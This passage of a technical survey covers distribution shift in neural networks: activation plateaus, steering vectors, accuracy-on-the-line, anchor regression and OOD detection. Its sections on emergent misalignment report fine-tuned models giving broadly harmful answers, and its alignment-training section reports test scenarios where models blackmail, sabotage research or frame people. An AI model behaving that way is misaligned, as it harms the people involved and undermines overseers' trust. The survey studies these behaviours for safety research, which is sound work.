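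Other replies were sceptical. One commenter proposed comparing $f(kx)$ with $k f(x)$ on an ordinary image classifier, and expected the claim to fail. Millidge answered that he meant a linear space between a nonlinear encoder and a nonlinear decoder, not the mapping from input to output, which is clearly nonlinear. He guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear. Another reply cited work showing that concept encodings also have nonlinear parts, which a linear method would miss. Millidge had similarly worried that people may find linear features because those are the ones they can recognise.

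Some of his evidence concerns straight lines in weight space, which differ from straight lines in activation space. His clarification also doesn't settle how the model extrapolates, because a nonlinear decoder can do anything with states that never occurred in training. We can find out what it does only by taking steps of different sizes and observing the output.

### Plateaus and sudden changes

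In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and rotated them in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The predicted probabilities for the next token barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, forming a flat region, or plateau. When they started instead from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The plateau therefore surrounds activations that text produces, not every vector of similar size.

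Moving from one real activation to another gives a similar result. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They moved the activation after the first layer in 50 equal steps from one prompt's value to the other's. The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped close to the second's and stayed there. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a "cloud of mist" and a "cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

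They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly, but Gemma models did not.

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding the feedforward outputs fixed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so they aren't simply the levelling-off that normalisation causes.

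Small differences between regions can compound over many layers. Suppose each layer multiplies distances by 1.2 near a boundary and by 0.9 elsewhere. After 20 layers, distances near the boundary are about 38 times their original size, while distances elsewhere are about 12% of theirs.

### Random and meaningful directions

One explanation for the plateaus is that the model corrects errors. If stored concepts interfere with one another, later layers need to suppress the small errors this causes while still responding to real changes in a concept. Moving along a concept's direction should then change the output after a shorter distance than moving in a random direction.

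Early tests seemed to confirm this. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations of GPT-2 small, which typically have a length of about 56, towards two kinds of target. The output changed fastest after an average distance of about 21 when the target was another real activation, and about 26 when it was a random point drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations.

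Lee and Heimersheim identified a flaw in this comparison from the earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel. The direction from $x$ to a target is the target minus $x$, so a step along it also removes part of the original activation. They instead stepped along the difference between two unrelated activations. They took steps as long as 101 at a middle layer of GPT-2 small, where activations are about 82 apart on average. The difference between two real activations then had almost the same effect as the difference between two random vectors with matching covariance. Both changed the output more than completely random directions, which are chosen without regard to how much activations vary along them. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report that he was less confident in its result about directions.

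Lee and Heimersheim also tested directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions had more effect than completely random ones, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched ones.

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) computed a contrastive direction between English and Mandarin by averaging the activations of thirty English prompts, averaging those of their Mandarin translations, and taking the difference. It did the same for male and female subjects and for Python and Haskell code. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, rotating an activation along these directions changed the later layers at much smaller angles than rotating it along random or SAE directions. With English prompts, the share of Mandarin in Qwen3's output peaked at about 80%, after a rotation of about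 20° along the language direction.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether models treat such directions differently from mixtures of them. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the components of a step along two perpendicular directions, each divided by the distance at which that direction alone breaks the plateau. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with the curve

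$$|s_1|^p+|s_2|^p=1.$$

If $p=2$, an equal mixture breaks the plateau at the same scaled distance as either direction alone, and if $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far. Across 318 pairs of contrastive directions in Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30, compared with about 2.0 for random directions and for the main directions of variation in the data. Values for contrastive directions were also above 2 in five other models.

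The difference is consistent but small, since at $p=2.3$ a mixture has to go only about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of $p$ is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small network whose features they knew exactly, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to going 12–15% further. They also point out that the plateaus may have another cause. For example, the layers may generally tend to move unusual states back towards the ones that text produces.

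In their sample outputs, steps combine sensibly. When Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about meeting someone, a 30° rotation towards "poverty" led it to describe a man too poor to buy food, and a 30° rotation towards a mixture of "poverty" and "female" led it to describe a homeless woman.

### Very large steps

A step can be too long even along a meaningful direction. In most transformers, each block normalises the activation before computing what to add to it, so what it adds depends only on the activation's direction. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $x+\alpha v$ approaches that of $v$, and the block adds nearly the same vector whatever $x$ was. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) saw this in preliminary experiments in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, where the layers' effect on very large activations approached adding a constant.

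If the steering vector $v$ is perpendicular to the activation $x$ and the step is as long as $x$, the activation turns by 45°. If the step is ten times as long, it turns by 84°, and only about a tenth of the normalised activation's length comes from the text. The later layers then respond mostly to the steering vector. They can recover the context only through attention to other tokens, and steering may have altered those too.

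### Carrying a steering vector to new text

Finlayson and colleagues describe the plateaus as basins that attract activations, and steering as a move from one basin to another. To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, they made a steering vector by subtracting the average layer 16 activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia. They added it to activations from English text and checked whether the most likely next token was Chinese. Half of the 20,000 test tokens came from held-out Wikipedia text and half from other web pages, which were out of distribution for the vector.

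The table compares four ways of choosing the step size. The adaptive method moves each activation to the point in the next basin where small movements change the later layers least. The last row gives the result of choosing the best step for each token after seeing the outputs.

| Step size | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
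| Best fixed multiple | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

(The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.)

The vector worked about as well on web pages as on Wikipedia, and better after its length was adjusted. The adaptive method's advantage over a fixed step was larger on the web pages, which suggests that the right distance varies with the text more than the right direction does. But this is an easy test of transfer, because both sources are English prose and English and Chinese have different scripts. The score also depends only on the script of the next token, so a Chinese token that made no sense in context would still count as a success.

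Steering also skips the earlier layers' processing of unfamiliar input. It starts with an activation that those layers computed from ordinary text, then moves it in a chosen direction. Unfamiliar text has to pass through the earlier layers first, and may produce an activation that is displaced in some other direction or has weakened features, as unfamiliar images did in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. A model that responds well to steering towards Chinese can therefore still have trouble understanding Chinese text.

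Linear probes depend on the earlier layers in the same way. A probe is accurate on new text only if the model still represents the concept along the direction the probe learned. Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on image embeddings that also worked on new combinations of familiar factors, but the classifiers were less accurate for models whose embeddings were less additive.

### Emergent misalignment

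Fine-tuning can also move a model's activations along a single direction, and researchers have tested the result on ordinary prompts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training examples specify how the model should write code but not how it should answer other questions, so the change in those answers depends on how the model generalises.

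Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. A single rank-one adapter was enough. Such an adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W$ of one layer unchanged and trains two vectors, $a$ and $b$, so that the layer computes

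$$Wx+(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

The adapter always moves the layer's output along the fixed direction $b$. The input determines only how far the output moves and whether it moves forwards or backwards. A change along a single direction at one layer can therefore produce broad changes in behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for such a direction in fully trained models. They subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's activations made its answers broadly misaligned, and removing the component along it from fine-tuned models' activations made them aligned again. Models fine-tuned on different datasets had similar vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.8 (angles below 37°), and removing the component along one model's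 vector also realigned other models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to the parts of the model that produce the change. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers, by how far each moved the activation along that model's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

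Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads cut the rate of misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts. All three datasets also consist of advice, so the test can't show whether a model trained on something else would rely on the same heads.

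### Why training prefers the general change

A model could fit the insecure-code examples without becoming broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues trained models that give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work, but penalising changes to the model's answers on those subjects did. So a narrow solution exists, but ordinary training produces the broad one instead.

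They offer three reasons. The general solution is more efficient because it lowers the training loss more for a weight change of a given size. It is more stable because small disturbances to it raise the training loss less. It also changes the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text more, which suggests it uses a distinction the model had already learned.

Efficiency matters for the same reason that a linear model relies on a strong spurious cue. If a general change raises the required output four times as much per unit of weight as a narrow change does, the minimum-norm solution gets 94% of the increase from the general change.

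*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule. It found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a firm theoretical basis and that they haven't used them to predict how a new model will generalise. They also ran no pre-training experiments, so the role of pre-training remains a hypothesis.

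### Challenges to a single direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a single direction describes emergent misalignment in general. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. They then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data.

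| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This conflicts with the finding by Soligo and colleagues of a shared direction that also covered insecure code, though their use of different models may explain part of the disagreement. The safest reading is that datasets in a similar format lead to a similar direction, and that a direction from one fine-tuned model needs testing before anyone relies on it in another.

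The length of the training examples also matters, though it has nothing to do with their meaning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After equalising the lengths, the experimenters could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly across prompts. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The further away a prompt was, the less misaligned the model's answer became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest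 correlation, so the relation is probably weaker for a single prompt.

This result is compatible with a shared direction of change, because a shared direction doesn't imply that a model will misbehave equally on every prompt. In the rank-one formula, the direction $b$ is the same for every prompt, but the distance moved, $a\cdot x$, can be large for prompts like the training data and close to zero for others.

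But when Li and colleagues made smaller changes to the test prompts, by paraphrasing them or adding random tokens, neither a prompt's distance from the training data nor the supposedly shared misalignment direction predicted how the answers would change. They had more success when they fitted a separate direction for each training dataset, using the original model's activations on the unaltered prompts and the fine-tuned model's scores on them. In all the models they tested, how far an altered prompt lay along that direction predicted reasonably well how misaligned the answer would be.

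## What measured shifts imply for building robust models

Researchers chose most of the shifts in the experiments above, so they knew the direction of each. When a hospital replaces its scanners or a camera moves to another forest, many things change at once, and nobody knows the direction in advance. The first regularity researchers found in such shifts concerned how models differ from one another, not the direction of the shift.

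### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. For each of several shifts, they plotted every model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line.

The axes of these plots use the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns accuracies of 50%, 84% and 97.7% into 0, 1 and 2. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a new set of photographs collected in nearly the same way, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.997. The $R^2$ was 0.990 for images with added fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models usually lost accuracy under these shifts, but by a predictable amount. Training longer, using more data or changing the size of a model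 moved it along the same line.

Each point on this line is a different model tested on the same shift, so the line doesn't show that the shift was linear in any of the three senses, or that accuracy falls in proportion to distance.

A simple theory explains how such a line can arise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and the inputs of each class are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length one then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length one, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. This gives

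$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every model. If $\Delta$ is random, the second term is small, because a random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. With $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=\sigma=1$ and 10,000 dimensions, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% OOD accuracy, and the random term changes this by about 0.1 percentage points. If an adversary points $\Delta$ directly against $\theta$, OOD accuracy falls to 74%. In this theory, the line appears because the shift has no particular relation to the features the models use.

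The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy was much weaker when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions to CIFAR-10 images, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. Equal noise in all directions can reduce the accuracy of some classifiers much more than others. For example, a classifier that uses a feature with class means of ±2 and variance 1 is 97.7% accurate, as is one that uses a feature with class means of ±0.2 and variance 0.01. Adding noise of variance 1 to both features reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 92% and the second's to 58%, so ID accuracy no longer predicts OOD accuracy. Noise that doubles each feature's variance would reduce both to 92%.

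On tissue slides from a new hospital, there was no linear relationship between models' in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Strong data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, reduced this variation but didn't remove it.

### What later studies found

When accuracy follows a line, researchers can estimate OOD accuracy without labels by measuring how often pairs of networks agree with each other. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rate follows the same line as accuracy in these cases. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that this method fails when the training data contain a spurious correlation. The accuracies then form a moon shape instead of a line, and the agreement rates form another moon above it, so agreement overestimates OOD accuracy.

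The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as a spurious cue and some labels deliberately wrong. Models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were. In a second test, on satellite images, the reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

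A positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across a whole test set can also hide a negative correlation within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several benchmarks. They then searched the OOD test set for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse, and checked the selection on models they hadn't used in the search. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them.

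Both numbers can be right, because a stronger model can be less accurate on the selected images and still more accurate overall. Suppose the selected images make up 77% of the test set, and a weaker model classifies 80% of them and 50% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 73%. A stronger model that classifies 75% of the selected images and 95% of the rest correctly has an overall accuracy of about 80%.

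Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation, so the search did more than pick out hard cases. In a wildlife benchmark, the selected photographs included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while the others looked more like the training data. The selected subsets varied in size, and in a benchmark that tests on sketches, Salaudeen and colleagues could select only 6% of the images before the correlation rose above −0.3.

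In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. This claim seems too strong. A correlation of −0.3 makes ID accuracy a poor guide for choosing a model, but it doesn't reverse the ranking, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. The search also looks for the worst subset, which may not resemble the data a model is used on.

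Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if a shift reliably tests whether models depend on a spurious correlation, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy shouldn't have a strong positive correlation across models. Most popular benchmarks show that pattern, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features.

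### Benchmarks that separate kinds of shift

More informative benchmarks change one thing at a time. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) tested how well image classifiers handle changes in an object's position. She trained networks on 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 images centred in a 48-pixel frame, then tested them with images at every position in the frame, up to 8 pixels from the centre horizontally and vertically. This gave a 17 by 17 grid of accuracies for each network.

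| Convolutional network | Training images | Accuracy at the centre | Accuracy at the worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Unaltered | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Group normalisation | Unaltered | 91.5% | 88.0% |
| Group normalisation | Randomly flipped and moved by up to 4 pixels | 96.0% | 95.6% |

Training on images moved by up to 4 pixels made the network almost equally accurate on images moved by 8 pixels. Without augmentation, a vision transformer and a fully connected network lost far more accuracy than convolutional networks did, as much as 30–50%.

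The transformer also shows that variation in other directions is a poor substitute. A collection of augmentations that excluded movement raised its accuracy on centred images from 77.6% to 95.1%, but hardly improved its robustness to movement. When Gunasekar included movement, the transformer stayed accurate across the grid. (On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks became robust even without movement in the augmentations, but she cautions that this didn't hold on every dataset.)

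Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, varied the distance of the shift instead. They used an image generator, which turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. They trained classifiers on pictures from one half of the space of codes, then tested them on pictures from regions that overlapped less and less with that half. Accuracy fell even though the pictures looked much the same to people, and the drop was roughly proportional to the average distance between a test image and its nearest training image. This relationship is also linear, but it describes one model across shifts of different sizes, while the line found by Miller and colleagues compares many models on one shift.

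Doubling the number of training images from the same half of the space barely changed the drop in accuracy, but training on images from the whole space removed it. Augmentation made the decline less steep, though accuracy still fell by about 10%. The experiments tested a few randomly chosen directions in the generator's space, so the proportional decline may not hold in a direction that especially affects a classifier.

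Neither benchmark changes the correct answer for a given input. In practice, the inputs and the rule linking them to the answer often change together. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measures the two changes separately, using hourly data from 207 towers that record how ecosystems exchange carbon, water and energy with the air. Models predict these flows from 13 inputs, such as air temperature and satellite measurements of vegetation. The test data come from later years at the same towers, from randomly chosen new towers, or from the 40 warmest towers.

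Fries and colleagues measure the shift in inputs by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. To measure the change in the rule linking inputs to answers, they fit a model on the training data, then weight the test data to resemble the training inputs. For example, if the classifier gives a test input an 80% chance of being from the test set, its weight is $0.2/0.8=0.25$. They then compare the model's error on the weighted test data with its error on held-out training data. If the test error is still higher, this suggests that the same inputs now go with different answers.

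The inputs shifted least for later years, more for new towers and most for warm towers, but the rule linking inputs to flows didn't change in the same order. For water loss, the rule changed markedly for later years and warm towers, and less for randomly chosen new towers. The rule changes partly because soil and undergrowth affect the flows but aren't among the inputs, and a method that corrects only for unfamiliar inputs can't fix this. The measurement of the rule also works only where training and test inputs overlap, so it can't show how the rule changes beyond the training support.

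Typical errors hid large differences between methods. Group DRO trains a network to do well on its worst group of training data, but this didn't prevent large errors at the worst test towers. Its error on the median tower was close to an ordinary network's. But for weekly water loss at the warm towers, its 90th-percentile error was 7.3 in the benchmark's units, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary network and 6.6 for always predicting a constant.

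### Varying the training data in the right directions

These results support varying the training data along the directions that are likely to change, which is the most direct remedy. In the earlier two-axis example from linear regression theory, the excess risk was 1.02 after a shift along the axis with a training variance of 0.01. Raising that variance to 0.25 reduces the risk to 0.05. Achieving the same reduction without changing the variance would take about 20 times as many training examples.

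Pre-training can add this variation too. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet moved wildlife classifiers to a different line but left satellite-image classifiers on the old one. They suggest, but haven't tested, that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which all have the same overhead view.

Augmentation also assumes that the designer knows how transforming an input changes the correct answer. Shifting a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° turns it into a 9. Like a feature map, an augmentation can make a model confidently wrong if its assumption is false. If the designer doesn't know how the answer changes, new labelled data are safer, and a few observations just past the edge of the training range can be as useful as many inside it.

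### Protecting against bounded shifts

Sometimes the training data already vary in the right direction, but not by enough. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2018) introduces a method that protects a linear model against larger shifts of the same kind. The method uses an anchor $A$, a variable that influences the other variables but isn't influenced by them, such as the hospital that a record came from.

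Let $r=Y-b\cdot X$ be the error of a linear model with weights $b$, and let $P_A r$ be the part of this error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. With all variables centred, anchor regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_A r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

If the anchor is the hospital, $P_A r$ is the average error at each hospital. The second term therefore penalises differences between hospitals' average errors, as *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) explains. When the strength parameter $\gamma$ is 1, the two terms add up to the squared error of ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ gives more protection against shifts.

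The guarantee assumes that all relationships are linear and that the anchor adds a vector $MA$ to the variables, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. The anchor solution then has the smallest possible worst-case squared error over all shifts $v$ that replace $MA$ and satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]\preceq\gamma\,M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}.$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction, the mean square of the shift is at most $\gamma$ times that of the shift the anchor caused in training. The guarantee therefore covers shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large as those in training, but no shifts in directions where the anchor never moved the data. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) stresses that each value of $\gamma$ corresponds exactly to one such class of shifts.

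Suppose two instruments measure a quantity $Y$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The first has random noise of variance 2 but no bias. The second has no noise, but it reads 1 too high at one training hospital and 1 too low at the other. The table shows how the mean squared error at a new hospital depends on the second instrument's bias there.

| Strength $\gamma$ | Weights on the two instruments | Bias of 1 | Bias of 3 | Bias of 6 |
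|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 0.31 and 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Extremely large | 0.33 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With $\gamma=9$, the guarantee covers biases of up to 3, but the error is larger when the bias is no worse than in training. An extremely large $\gamma$ removes the dependence on the second instrument, which *Anchor regression* considers too conservative when shifts are moderate.

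Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the named direction. If the first instrument instead develops a bias of 3 at the new hospital, while the second keeps its usual bias of 1, least squares has an error of 0.76 and anchor regression with $\gamma=9$ has an error of 1.45. Anchor regression does worse because it has moved weight onto the first instrument.

*Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) describes how to compute the solution by applying ordinary least squares to altered data, in which the part of every variable that the anchor predicts is multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. This closely resembles widening the training data. In the example, $\gamma=9$ has the same effect as changing the second instrument's biases from ±1 to ±3.

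Stretching the data in this way gives the right answer only if effects are linear in that direction, so that tripling a hospital's difference triples its effect on the average error. The guarantee also fails if hospitals change a slope instead of adding a constant. For example, if the second instrument multiplied $Y$ by a different factor at each hospital, the average error would be zero at every hospital because $Y$ has mean zero, so the penalty would have no effect. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) extends the method from predicting averages to predicting whole distributions, but its models are still linear in the inputs. For a neural network, the guarantee could apply at most to the last layer, and only if the shift adds a constant vector to the features.

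### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A designer who can't anticipate the shift may prefer a system that recognises unfamiliar inputs and abstains. The designer can train the model with a loss that makes abstaining its default output. More commonly, designers add a detector that scores each input for unfamiliarity and rejects those above a threshold.

Choosing a more accurate classifier doesn't reliably improve detection of unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, measuring how often a detector ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one. Among classifiers with accuracies up to about 76%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among the more accurate ones, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Many of the less accurate classifiers were adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy and narrows the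 gaps between class scores, so accuracy itself may not explain even the positive correlation.

A model can also misclassify inputs that look familiar to it. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 copies of a classifier for radar images and recorded what share of each test set looked in-distribution in the classifier's internal features. This share was significantly correlated with accuracy on only one of the four datasets, where the correlation was at most 0.36 and so accounted for at most 13% of the variation between copies. Because the study compares copies of a model rather than individual images, it doesn't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that distance from the training data helps predict which images a network gets wrong.

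A detector based on plain distance ignores direction. In the two-axis regression example, moving an input 3 units along the well-covered axis adds 0.09 to the expected squared error, and moving it 1 unit along the other axis adds 1. A distance threshold of 2 would reject the first input and accept the second. Dividing each squared distance by the training variance in that direction ranks the two correctly, but this relies on the target being linear.

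When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the inputs a detector rejects can also be familiar ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them while rejecting 5% of familiar inputs. Only about 15% of the inputs it rejects are then unfamiliar. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected inputs. False alarms are easier to handle in medical imaging, where a doctor can look at the extra scans, than in a car at speed, which can't always wait for help.

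### Breadth in alignment training

Language models face the same choice between training on the expected test and training more broadly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied this choice in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their tests place a model in fictional scenarios that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

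Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. Rewriting the responses so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant faces no temptation itself and has no tools to act with. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did about as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios had mainly improved scores on the tests themselves, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

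Unlike the test-like scenarios, the advice data can't have worked by teaching the model what to do in the test. The content of the responses mattered at least as much as the situations. The last step in preparing the data was to rewrite each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%, close to where it started, so distance from the test doesn't explain the success on its own.

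Other kinds of variety also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmlessness training gave a smaller improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Kutasov and colleagues propose that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to behavior learned in pre-training, including from fiction about AIs. They tested only a limited set of scenarios, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

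*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that examples alone don't determine the result. The researchers trained models on documents about how the model should behave before fine-tuning the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents used in the earlier training. As with the sine and its polynomial, the same data allow more than one way to extrapolate.

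These successes may not be typical. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update describes the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team and doesn't report an experiment. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized poorly, and they had to search for data that did better.

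Targeted training can also carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in long conversations designed to provoke them, and in larger models. The agents optimised several safety benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged solutions that fit only one. All of this evidence supports training on varied, well-explained examples, but it doesn't show how far their effect extends, because nobody has measured the direction or distance of these changes in situation.

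### Testing by direction and distance

An average OOD score depends on how often the test data shift in each direction. The table gives hypothetical error rates for two medical image classifiers under three kinds of shift, each at three distances.

| Shift | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5%, 6%, 7% | 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Rotation | 5%, 6%, 7% | 3%, 3%, 3% |
| New scanner | 5%, 6%, 7% | 4%, 10%, 22% |

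Both classifiers have an average error of 6%, but A is much safer for a hospital that is about to replace its scanners, while B is better for one that is keeping them.

More test data won't reveal the problem if the shifts point in random directions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1% of its length along any given direction, which is also why the random term in Miller and colleagues' theory was so small. A model could therefore fail badly along one direction and still pass almost every random test, so testers have to choose directions deliberately.

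Some directions of shift come from knowledge of the application, such as a new scanner, a warmer climate or a different kind of user. Others come from the data. Differences in average inputs between existing hospitals or cameras show how environments tend to vary, and a model's slope is least certain in directions where the training inputs or features hardly varied. A search for the small changes that harm the model most can add directions that nobody thought of.

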